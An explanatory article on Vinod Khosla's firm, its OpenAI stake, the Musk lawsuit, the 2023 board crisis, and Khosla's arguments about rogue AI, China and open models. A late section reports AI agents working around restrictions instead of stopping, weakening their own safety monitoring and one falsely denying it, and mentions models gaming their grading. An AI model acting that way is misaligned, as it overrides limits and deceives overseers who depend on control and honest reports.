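# Khosla Ventures and Vinod Khosla's views on AI risk

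## The firm and its 2019 investment in OpenAI

Khosla Ventures is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. It raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Vinod Khosla, who had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982, started the firm in 2004. In 2019 the firm invested $50 million in OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later released ChatGPT, and was the first venture firm to invest there. Khosla has since argued in public that China is a far greater danger than AI escaping human control, that the most advanced models should stay closed, and that AI will end up doing most human work. Because he is an investor in one of the companies these arguments concern, it makes sense to look at the investment first.

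In the debate Khosla joined, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims against human wishes. Khosla calls this "sentient AI", which is a little misleading, since a system could go rogue without feeling anything. People who worry about rogue AI often speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk from AI. An open model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download. People in the debate often call such models "open source".

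### How the firm invests

Khosla trained as an engineer in Delhi and Pittsburgh, took a business degree at Stanford, ran Sun until 1984 and joined the venture firm Kleiner Perkins in 1986. One investment from his time there explains much of how he has worked since. Kleiner put about $3 million into Juniper Networks, a maker of internet routers that Khosla helped to start, and made about $7 billion, more than 2,000 times its money. He also backed Go Corporation, a maker of pen-operated computers that was one of Silicon Valley's larger failures, but the loss hardly mattered financially. An investor who can lose only the stake, and who occasionally makes 2,000 times that amount, can be wrong most of the time and still profit. The expensive mistakes are missing the rare huge winner and accepting a limit on what it pays, such as the one in OpenAI's 2019 terms.

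Khosla paid for his new firm's first two funds himself. In 2009 he began taking money from limited partners, outside investors such as pension funds and endowments. On its website Khosla Ventures offers to help founders build "bold, early, impactful ventures". It labels its holdings by stage, with the rocket company Rocket Lab under "seed", OpenAI and the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems under "early", and the payments company Stripe under "growth". The site naturally favours the firm's winners, but the list still shows a taste for technical risk, including superhot geothermal drilling and kidneys from genetically engineered pigs. Some of these bets take a long time to pay off; the battery company QuantumScape returned more than $1 billion to the firm after roughly ten years.

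The firm managed about $15 billion in 2021 and has kept raising larger funds. Dina (2026) reports in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever* that the firm was in talks in July 2026 to raise as much as $5.5 billion, a year after closing a set of funds worth around $4 billion. It planned to invest about $1 billion in the youngest startups, roughly $2 billion in slightly older ones and $2.5 billion in mature companies, though the figures came from unnamed people and could still change. Early investing would take a little over half of the money, a smaller majority than the firm's reputation might suggest, which reflects how much capital AI companies now need at later stages.

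### The deal, step by step

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described a $1 billion endowment from wealthy backers, the most prominent of whom was Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. Musk worried that AI could run amok and that a single company could own the rights to AGI. In early 2018 he stepped down from OpenAI's board and reduced his support. OpenAI said at the time that he left because Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. Later accounts, including Khosla's, attribute the break to a fight over who would run OpenAI.

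OpenAI needed money. Training its system for the video game Dota 2 cost millions in computing, according to Kahn, and OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Google and other corporate rivals owned their data centres and did not pay market rates for server time. OpenAI also suspected that reaching AGI would require ever larger experiments, so its bills were going to grow. In March 2019 Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that could take outside investment.

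OpenAI's capped-profit company let investors earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, while a nonprofit board kept control. For the first round the multiple was 100, and any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI argued that AGI, if it ever arrived, would be worth many times the caps, so most of the value would reach humanity at large. The argument has some logic, but investors had to give up the very large returns that venture capital depends on. Under a 100-fold cap, Kleiner's $7 billion from Juniper would have been limited to $300 million.

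Altman's search for funds led him to Khosla, whom he already knew well. Altman recalls in a testimonial on the firm's website that the two had dinner every couple of months for years. Khosla Ventures committed $50 million in 2018 and completed the investment in 2019, at a valuation of $1 billion. The stake was in OpenAI's for-profit arm, since nobody can buy a share of a nonprofit, but Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, writes that the money went into what was then a nonprofit. The imprecision may come from the timing, because Khosla committed the money before Altman announced the for-profit arm.

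Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment in OpenAI was, by Khosla's account, twice the size of any first investment he had made in 40 years. *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a March 2026 interview in which Khosla told Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, that this was also the only time in the firm's history that he "sent an apology letter" to his limited partners. He told them that he was going ahead and knew "how foolhardy this looks". OpenAI had no clear commercial model, and its legal structure was so odd that Khosla called it "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that the usual checks before buying a stake did not work. *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023) relays his admission that the firm invested without considering that the nonprofit's board, not Altman, had the final say. He trusted his relationship with Altman.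 "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't," he said, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him.

Khosla has accurately described himself as "the first venture investor in OpenAI", but headlines that shorten this to "first backer" are wrong. Donors had funded the nonprofit for years, and Kahn reported in 2019 that the first for-profit round also included a charitable foundation belonging to Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Khosla's remark to Shontell that Altman had "no other source" of money also needs qualifying. It may well have felt true in 2018, but by July 2019 Microsoft had agreed to put in $1 billion, twenty times what Khosla invested.

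### Why Khosla says he did it

Khosla says he invested for geopolitical reasons. Google had formidable AI, and the Chinese search company Baidu had opened a facility near Google's campus in Mountain View and was hiring engineers there. "I thought there needed to be another AI effort in the West," he said in the March 2026 interview that Lichtenberg reports. He added that he wished China no harm but did not want it to "dominate us with their AI".

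Khosla gave this explanation seven years after the event, having since argued in public that the United States is in a technological and economic war with China, so it would be easy to read his later views back into the deal. In December 2023, he gave a simpler reason for the size of the bet, his conviction that AI would transform everything. On its website, the firm gives a third reason, that OpenAI was the company best placed to build "beneficial, human-aligned intelligence". These reasons are compatible, and Kahn's 2019 article names Baidu and Tencent among OpenAI's competitors, so Khosla could plausibly have been concerned about Baidu at the time. But the evidence that China weighed heavily in 2019 is his own recollection. The letter to the limited partners might settle the question, but so far only Khosla's paraphrase of it is public.

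Khosla wanted a second Western contender in case China built AGI first. That motive also has little to do with safety as OpenAI's founders used the word. Musk, one of those founders, wanted a counterweight to Google because he feared what one company might do with AGI.

### What the cap allowed, and what the stake is worth

An investment of $50 million at a $1 billion valuation buys 5% of the company. (If the $1 billion was the value before the investment, the share is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, but Mathews, citing The Information, also gives 5%.) A 100-fold cap limits the return to $5 billion, which is what a 5% stake is worth when the company is worth $100 billion. An undiluted investor would have gained nothing from growth beyond that point. The table counts value on paper as if OpenAI had paid it out.

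| OpenAI's valuation | Undiluted 5% stake, no cap | The same stake with the 100-fold cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $852 billion (spring 2026) | $42.6 billion | $5 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $5 billion |

OpenAI has since removed the cap on investors' returns. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the company would replace its capped-profit structure with one in which everyone holds ordinary stock, which has no limit on returns. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company that binds itself to a social purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received 27% of it and the nonprofit 26%. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was due everything above the investors' caps, and OpenAI argued in 2019 that humanity would collect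 this surplus because investors could not. That argument no longer applies, since the nonprofit now owns a stake like any other shareholder.

Lazarus gives OpenAI's valuation in late February 2026 as "between $730 and $840 million", but the figures should be in billions. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before that money, or $840 billion with it. The round later grew to $122 billion, which raised the total to the $852 billion that newspapers used in the spring. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the latest figure, $1.25 trillion, from a deal in November 2026. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

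Khosla Ventures' share of this is much less certain. OpenAI has issued many new shares, which reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. The only specific estimate comes from Parameter, a minor financial site, which put the 2019 position at about $1.5 billion, roughly 30 times the original investment. It used an unofficial table of shareholders from April 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Khosla Ventures has confirmed.

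That figure is surprisingly low. At a valuation of $852 billion, $1.5 billion is about 0.18% of the company, down from 5%. Ordinary fundraising does not shrink a stake that fast. Microsoft's share, for example, fell from 27% at the restructuring to a little over 23% in 2026. Mathews also reported in 2023, when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of its present valuation, that the stake was worth "billions". The firm may have sold shares since then. The restructuring may also have converted a capped claim into fewer shares than an uncapped one would have earned, but the terms for the 2019 investors are not public. It is also possible that the table is wrong.

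What the end of the cap meant for Khosla depends on how much of OpenAI the firm still owns. On Parameter's figure, the stake would be worth around $2.2 billion at the November valuation, well under the old $5 billion ceiling, so the ceiling would not yet have cost the firm anything. If the firm still held close to 5%, removing the ceiling would be worth more than $50 billion. The stake is probably nearer the low end, given how many shares OpenAI has issued since 2019, but "worth billions" is about as precise as the evidence allows. In October 2024 Khosla Ventures also raised $405 million, eight times its original investment, for a special vehicle to buy into OpenAI.

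### Musk's lawsuit and Khosla's part in it

In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now its president, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Khosla called the suit "sour grapes" from someone who had failed to stay committed. Musk replied on X that Khosla did not know what he was talking about.

Khosla gave a fuller version in March 2026, weeks before the trial. He said Musk "wanted to be CEO" and "it seems like he wanted it like a private fiefdom". By his account, when Musk did not get his way, he held Altman's team "hostage" by withholding the billion dollars he had promised, and Altman had to look elsewhere. Khosla added that he "wasn't privy" to OpenAI's internal battles and told his interviewer to take the account "with a grain of salt". Lichtenberg's article includes this caveat, but Lazarus's earlier write-up omits it, which makes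 the story read almost like eyewitness testimony.

Khosla's account is second-hand and comes from an investor whose stake the lawsuit threatened, since Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. At least one detail looks doubtful. Khosla says that Musk personally "had committed a billion dollars", whereas Kahn in 2019 attributed the billion to the whole group of founding backers. Musk actually donated roughly $38 million. Khosla's main point is better supported. Musk did propose in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by folding it into Tesla, and the other founders refused. Altman testified to the same worry at the trial. But AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Altman and Musk had both vied to be chief executive, which Khosla leaves out.

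Musk argued that he gave money to a charity and that its managers turned it into a business and grew rich. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury. He sought more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, not himself, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. His best evidence was Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Brockman described a chance "to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". By the time of the trial Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. The notes make it hard to accept that Musk alone behaved badly, though they do not show that Khosla was wrong about Musk's wish for control.

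OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions, that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had proposed a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Lichtenberg quotes, explained that a donor who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can generally only stop giving, unless the charity lied to obtain it. Musk had spent two years building a fraud case on that exception. Just before trial, his lawyers dropped fraud and most of their other claims, and went ahead with unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust.

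The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The court did not rule on AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the case. On May 18, the nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, including those against Microsoft.

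The finding depended on dates. According to The American Bazaar, a small outlet, the jury had to decide whether the harm behind the first count came before August 5, 2021, and whether the harm behind the second came before August 5, 2022. Those dates are exactly three years and two years before Musk filed in federal court, on August 5, 2024. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out that the verdict form covered only these questions of timing. The jurors did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, or on why Musk left, which is the part of the story that Khosla had told.

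Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said that letting the result stand would create "a precedent to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. No Ninth Circuit ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

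## The case against OpenAI's old board and against fear of rogue AI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in solidarity with Altman. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounted that by Monday, Microsoft had set up a research division for Altman and Brockman to run, more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever had apologised and wanted Altman back. Altman returned within days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

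While Altman was still out of a job, Khosla published an op-ed in The Information, a technology news site. He wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed AI's benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He singled out Toner's job title, director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as the kind that gives people "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate. He argued that the best companies follow the founders who risk everything for them, and that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". Khosla was also defending his own money. Mathews pointed out that investors' shares could easily have become worthless if the staff had left.

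The defence of founders makes sense for most venture capital investments, since the firm can lose no more than its stake. But OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit control because they thought badly built AGI could harm everyone, not only investors. The board had the power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. A background in AI policy seems at least as relevant to that job as experience of running startups.

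Khosla was angry that OpenAI's directors used their power in the crisis, but he had shown little concern before it about who controlled OpenAI. When the news site Semafor asked him about criticism from Musk and others of OpenAI's move away from a pure nonprofit, he answered that Altman "cared about the mission and what AI could do for humanity" (Albergotti, 2023, *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*). A year after the crisis he was fairly relaxed again, and told Semafor that the structure "works the current way", though it was "more constrained" (Albergotti, 2024, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*).

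### Did effective altruism cause the firing?

Khosla repeated the charge that December, telling a conference audience that the directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). The charge has some basis. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Platformer reported that the day after the firing, Sutskever told staff in effect that it served OpenAI's mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit, and that some of them took this to mean Altman was moving too fast.

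The vote count is a problem for Khosla's theory, though. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman. Semafor's journalists also said D'Angelo had "deep ties" to effective altruism, but Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* found their evidence thin.

The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports the fuller account Toner gave in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board", and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch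 from Twitter. She denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the firing. By her account, the conflict reached a crisis after she co-wrote a paper that rated the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival AI company, above OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. OpenAI sells AI products, so it had an obvious interest in a finding that safety was not the issue. Toner had no such interest, and her account agrees with WilmerHale's on the main point, that the cause was a loss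 of trust.

In May 2026, witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI criticized Altman's leadership. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with it for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former technology chief, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A former director who had voted to remove Altman described a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Altman said that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

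The evidence suggests that the board fired Altman because it distrusted him, and none of it shows that effective altruism caused the firing. The two may be related, since directors who take existential risk seriously will probably be less forgiving of a chief executive who misleads them, and the final quarrel was over a paper about safety. But Sutskever and Murati had the same complaint about Altman's honesty, which Khosla's explanation does not account for.

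Khosla's complaint about the board's competence is stronger. WilmerHale found that the directors acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect to destabilise the company. It also found that they acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Khosla's, writing in *The Economist* that companies' self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

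### The argument for fearing China more

Khosla's objection to the board was one application of a general view. He gave most of it in the December 2023 talk that Robison reported, and developed it at length in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a September 2024 essay on Khosla Ventures' website. The argument has five premises.

1. Rogue AI is possible but very unlikely, about as likely as an asteroid strike that destroys humanity.
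2. Whichever country leads in AI will lead the world economy, and its political values will spread with its wealth.
3. China wants that lead and would use it to spread authoritarian rule, so China is the larger danger by "orders of magnitude", and slowing down would make it worse.
4. The world will have many AIs, and they are unlikely all to turn against humanity at the same time.
5. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand our directions.

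Khosla's tone about rogue AI has varied considerably. In 2015 he called Musk's fear of AI "a valid concern and one we should pay attention to", but he thought it more manageable than Musk suggested and found gene editing scarier (Higginbotham, 2015, *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence*). By late 2023 he was dismissing existential risk as "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do, while accepting that AI posed real biological and cyber risks (interview summarised in Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley*, 2023). In the December talk he said the risk of sentient AI was "sort of not worthy of a conversation to be honest".

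Nine months later, Khosla discussed the risk of rogue AI at some length. In the essay he calls a malevolent, independent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and one "we must take seriously". He says that a "hard take-off", in which AI rapidly escapes human control, "is real and demands vigilance", and he wants heavy spending on safety research and, after testing, compulsory off switches. Elsewhere in the essay he calls the risk "small" and "remote". These statements are hard to reconcile, though he always treats China as the greater danger.

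Khosla's emphasis has since moved back towards China. In a slide deck also called *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, Khosla (2025) wrote that "the real nightmare is losing to bad regimes, not rogue code". He proposed to "overfund" safety without stopping progress, and called "doomtalk" a luxury of Ivy League academics. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026) describes a March 2026 interview in which Khosla said that the United States was in a "techno-economic war with China" and had to win. He now supports more safety work than he did in 2023, but he still ranks the dangers in the same order.

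### The asteroid comparison

Khosla gives no figures for the asteroid comparison, but other people have estimated both risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet, and about one in ten from AI that does not share human aims. Ord helped found the effective altruism movement, so Khosla might not accept him as a neutral judge. But in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

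Even the superforecasters' figure is 3,800 times Ord's estimate for asteroids. The AI estimates are less reliable, because astronomers can count craters and track large asteroids, while forecasters have no record of past AI takeovers to work from. The surveys also asked slightly different questions. The AI estimates could be far too high, but for Khosla's comparison to hold, even the most sceptical of these groups would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands, and he has offered no reason to think so.

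The comparison with China has a different problem, because the two outcomes differ in kind. A world under Chinese influence would still have people in it, who could one day change their government. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the dictatorship were permanent. The best version of Khosla's argument would be that AI surveillance might conceivably make it permanent, but he does not quite say this. He even entertains the idea that China will peak within a decade because of its ageing population, slowing growth and debt, and concludes that a declining China would be more desperate.

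### What winning the race would achieve

Khosla told Albergotti in 2023 that a country like Rwanda, or even Brazil, cannot afford its own AI, and that the winner of the technology race will determine "what political philosophy is dominant on the planet". Economic power does bring political influence, and a supplier of AI could well gain leverage over the countries that depend on it. It is less clear that there will be one winner. According to Gordon, Chinese models approach leading American ones in performance, and Airbnb already runs its customer-service chatbot on one made by Alibaba. Khosla himself argues in the essay that AI tools are becoming too cheap and easy to use for any single company to monopolise the technology, and if he is right, a single country would struggle to monopolise it too.

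Even if the United States wins, an American system can go rogue as easily as a Chinese one. Winning would reduce the risk only if American developers were more careful than Chinese ones, or if they used their lead to slow down and test their systems before the most dangerous step. People who fear rogue AI often make the second argument for staying ahead, and it is a serious one, but Khosla opposes slowing down. He would rather fund more safety research while development continues at full speed, which helps only if the research keeps up.

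### Many AIs, and AIs that understand

Whether many AIs would keep one another in check depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five leading systems and each has a 10% chance of turning against people. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If the companies train their systems in similar ways and the systems share a flaw, it could be close to 10%. A single rogue system may also be enough to cause great harm, since an attacker with a new virus does not need the other AIs' help. Khosla's picture of AIs fighting their "malicious counterparts" assumes that defence can keep pace with attack. That may be true, at least in cybersecurity, but he gives no evidence for it.

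His remark about understanding addresses an old worry that a powerful AI might take an order too literally and do something its owner never intended. "Either AI is powerful enough to understand and follow our direction or it isn't," he writes. That worry has faded for modern language models, and Khosla concedes that a fully independent AI may pose other, larger risks. But his argument groups understanding with following, and an AI could understand a direction without following it, just as an employee who embezzles usually understands the company's rules.

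AI companies disclosed several cases in October 2026 that show the difference. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, which makes it harder to call its behavior a misunderstanding. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. These incidents are very far from a takeover, but they suggest that systems from rival companies can fail in similar ways, which also weakens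 the hope that many AIs would check one another.

In the essay, Khosla cites several researchers to reassure readers about AI risk. One is Stuart Russell, who proposes building AI that is uncertain about its goals and so keeps asking for human approval. Russell proposed this because he thinks the usual way of building AI is dangerous, and companies have not adopted his approach as their standard design. Khosla also cites Paul Christiano's view that the problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend) "are not unsolvable". Christiano is a pioneer of training AI from human feedback and was then head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

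In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores, not for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. These views don't contradict the sentence that Khosla cited, because a problem can be solvable in principle and still not be solved in time. But anyone who trusts Christiano's judgement on AI risk should be much more worried than Khosla is.

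### Six million children

Khosla's most affecting argument is about the harm of delaying AI. Citing a study in *The Lancet* from about twenty years earlier, he writes that better primary care could prevent six million child deaths a year. He adds that AI could make such care almost free. He asks whether we should worry about "the remote possibility of sentient AI killing 6 million people" or about the certainty of those deaths, "year after year".

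The people he is arguing with mostly fear the death of everyone, about eight billion people. As an illustration, suppose that all six million lives would be lost if advanced AI were delayed by one year. Six million is 0.075% of eight billion, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Whether that is a large reduction depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

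| Estimate of the risk | Size | Share of it that a year's delay must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's asteroid figure, applied to AI | 0.0001% | Impossible (750 times the whole risk) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | About 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 0.75% |

If rogue AI were as unlikely as an asteroid strike, Khosla would be right and no delay could be justified. On the other estimates, a delay could plausibly be worthwhile, but the superforecasters' figure would require it to remove a fifth of the risk in one year, which would be difficult. Khosla's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the asteroid comparison, the premise he supports least.

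The six million figure is also too high for today. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023. If better care could prevent 63% of those deaths, the share that Khosla takes from *The Lancet*, the total would be about three million and the break-even point would fall to roughly 0.038 percentage points. A one-year delay would not cause all of those deaths, because children with malaria or pneumonia need medicines and nurses as well as advice, and doctors could still use existing models during a pause on building stronger ones.

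The arithmetic leaves out all the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Anyone who gives their lives even a little weight will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. On the other side, it leaves out the adults whom better medicine might save and the other benefits that people would have to wait for. It also assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If American companies paused and a less careful developer built the same system on schedule, the pause would lead to deaths without reducing the risk, and could even increase it. Khosla's concern about China is strongest here, because it is a reason to doubt that one country can make AI safer by slowing down alone.

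## The dispute with Marc Andreessen over open models, and Khosla's views on regulation

Khosla wants American companies to keep their most advanced models closed because he fears China. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), fears China just as much but wants open models to spread. They argued about this publicly in March 2024, and later events have raised problems for both positions.

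### Two investors worried about China

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on a16z's website in June 2023, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it, but thought existing laws and AI-powered defences could deal with them. He also thought it was too late to stop AI from spreading, since anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, whereas plutonium is hard to get. He called some supporters of regulation "Bootleggers", meaning businesses that profit when new rules shut out their competitors. In his view, the greatest risk was that China would win "global AI dominance". In a statement to the Senate the same year, he argued that open models should be free to spread and compete with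 those of the big companies.

Khosla shared most of that essay's views. At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in November 2023, he too dismissed fears of rogue AI and wanted to beat China, but he said he was "very much against open sourcing" AI. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023) published the recording, in which he presents this as an exception to his long support for open source. Sun had released NFS, a network file-sharing system that he considers the first major piece of open-source software, and his firm was the first investor in GitLab, which makes open-source tools for programmers. But he said publishing advanced AI would help China, and that slowing China down "by six months or a year" would be good for America.

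That aim is fairly modest, and easier to defend than the atomic bomb comparison Khosla became known for. He and Andreessen do not seem to have argued directly in 2023.

### The exchange of March 2024

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI set off the quarrel. On the first weekend of March 2024, Khosla posted on X that he fully supported Altman and that the lawsuits were "a massive distraction" from building AGI. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, quotes Khosla's reply: "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", a reference to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Khosla added that AI was "more serious for national security" and that beating China was "exactly what patriotism is about".

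Andreessen took the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, OpenAI would need security clearances, constant internal surveillance and hardened buildings with armed guards. He said it instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". China could bribe the cleaners to stick USB devices into laptops, he wrote, and he assumed, without offering evidence, that it was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) focused on that conclusion.

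Andreessen did not mean what he had posted, and wrote in reply to it, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He argued that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies of every size and open-source developers should be free to work on it, and that governments should not take over AI companies. He wanted to show that taking the Manhattan Project comparison seriously leads to a state-run AI industry. He called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

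Musk joined in, saying that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Khosla agreed that security was a problem and wanted the government to help the leading laboratories defend themselves against hackers. He wrote that such protection should be "required", which means that the government would impose security rules on companies such as OpenAI. He still opposed slowing these companies down, because he thought hostile states were the much bigger danger.

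Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that nobody was asking governments to ban closed AI, while some people were "heavily lobbying" them to ban or limit open AI. He said some of those people cited military and economic security, and others cited "the fantasy of existential risk".

Andreessen's accusation turned out to be nearly right. In an interview published in December 2024 in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024), Khosla said that he had long been "lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models". Andreessen had left out "state-of-the-art", an important qualifier because Khosla's ban would not affect older and smaller open models, and most developers who use open models could carry on as before.

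### What each man stood to gain

Open models compete with the products OpenAI sells, and often cost less. A ban on the best of them would therefore benefit Khosla, whose stake in OpenAI is probably worth billions. Andreessen had a financial interest in open models. In December 2023 his firm led an investment in Mistral, a French developer of open models, and he sits on the board of Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models openly. He ended his 2023 essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. But the firm had reportedly bought shares in OpenAI as well, so its interests were mixed.

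LeCun, whose employer also gained from open models, was more generous to Khosla than Andreessen had been. According to Benzinga, he said in May 2024 that Khosla could clearly profit from closed AI but was genuinely worried about China. That seems fair, because Khosla also held views on China that do not obviously affect OpenAI's share price. At Cerebral Valley, he wanted to ban TikTok "in a nanosecond" and said that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei could spy on much of the world through its network equipment.

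### When keeping the weights secret works

The Manhattan Project comparison fits AI in one respect. Training is the most expensive part of building a frontier model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free. Publishing the weights is closer to handing over a finished bomb than to publishing a physics paper, although running a very large model still takes costly hardware. The comparison fits badly in most other respects. The American government kept its bombs to itself, whereas OpenAI sells access to its models to hundreds of millions of people. The secrecy also did not last. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

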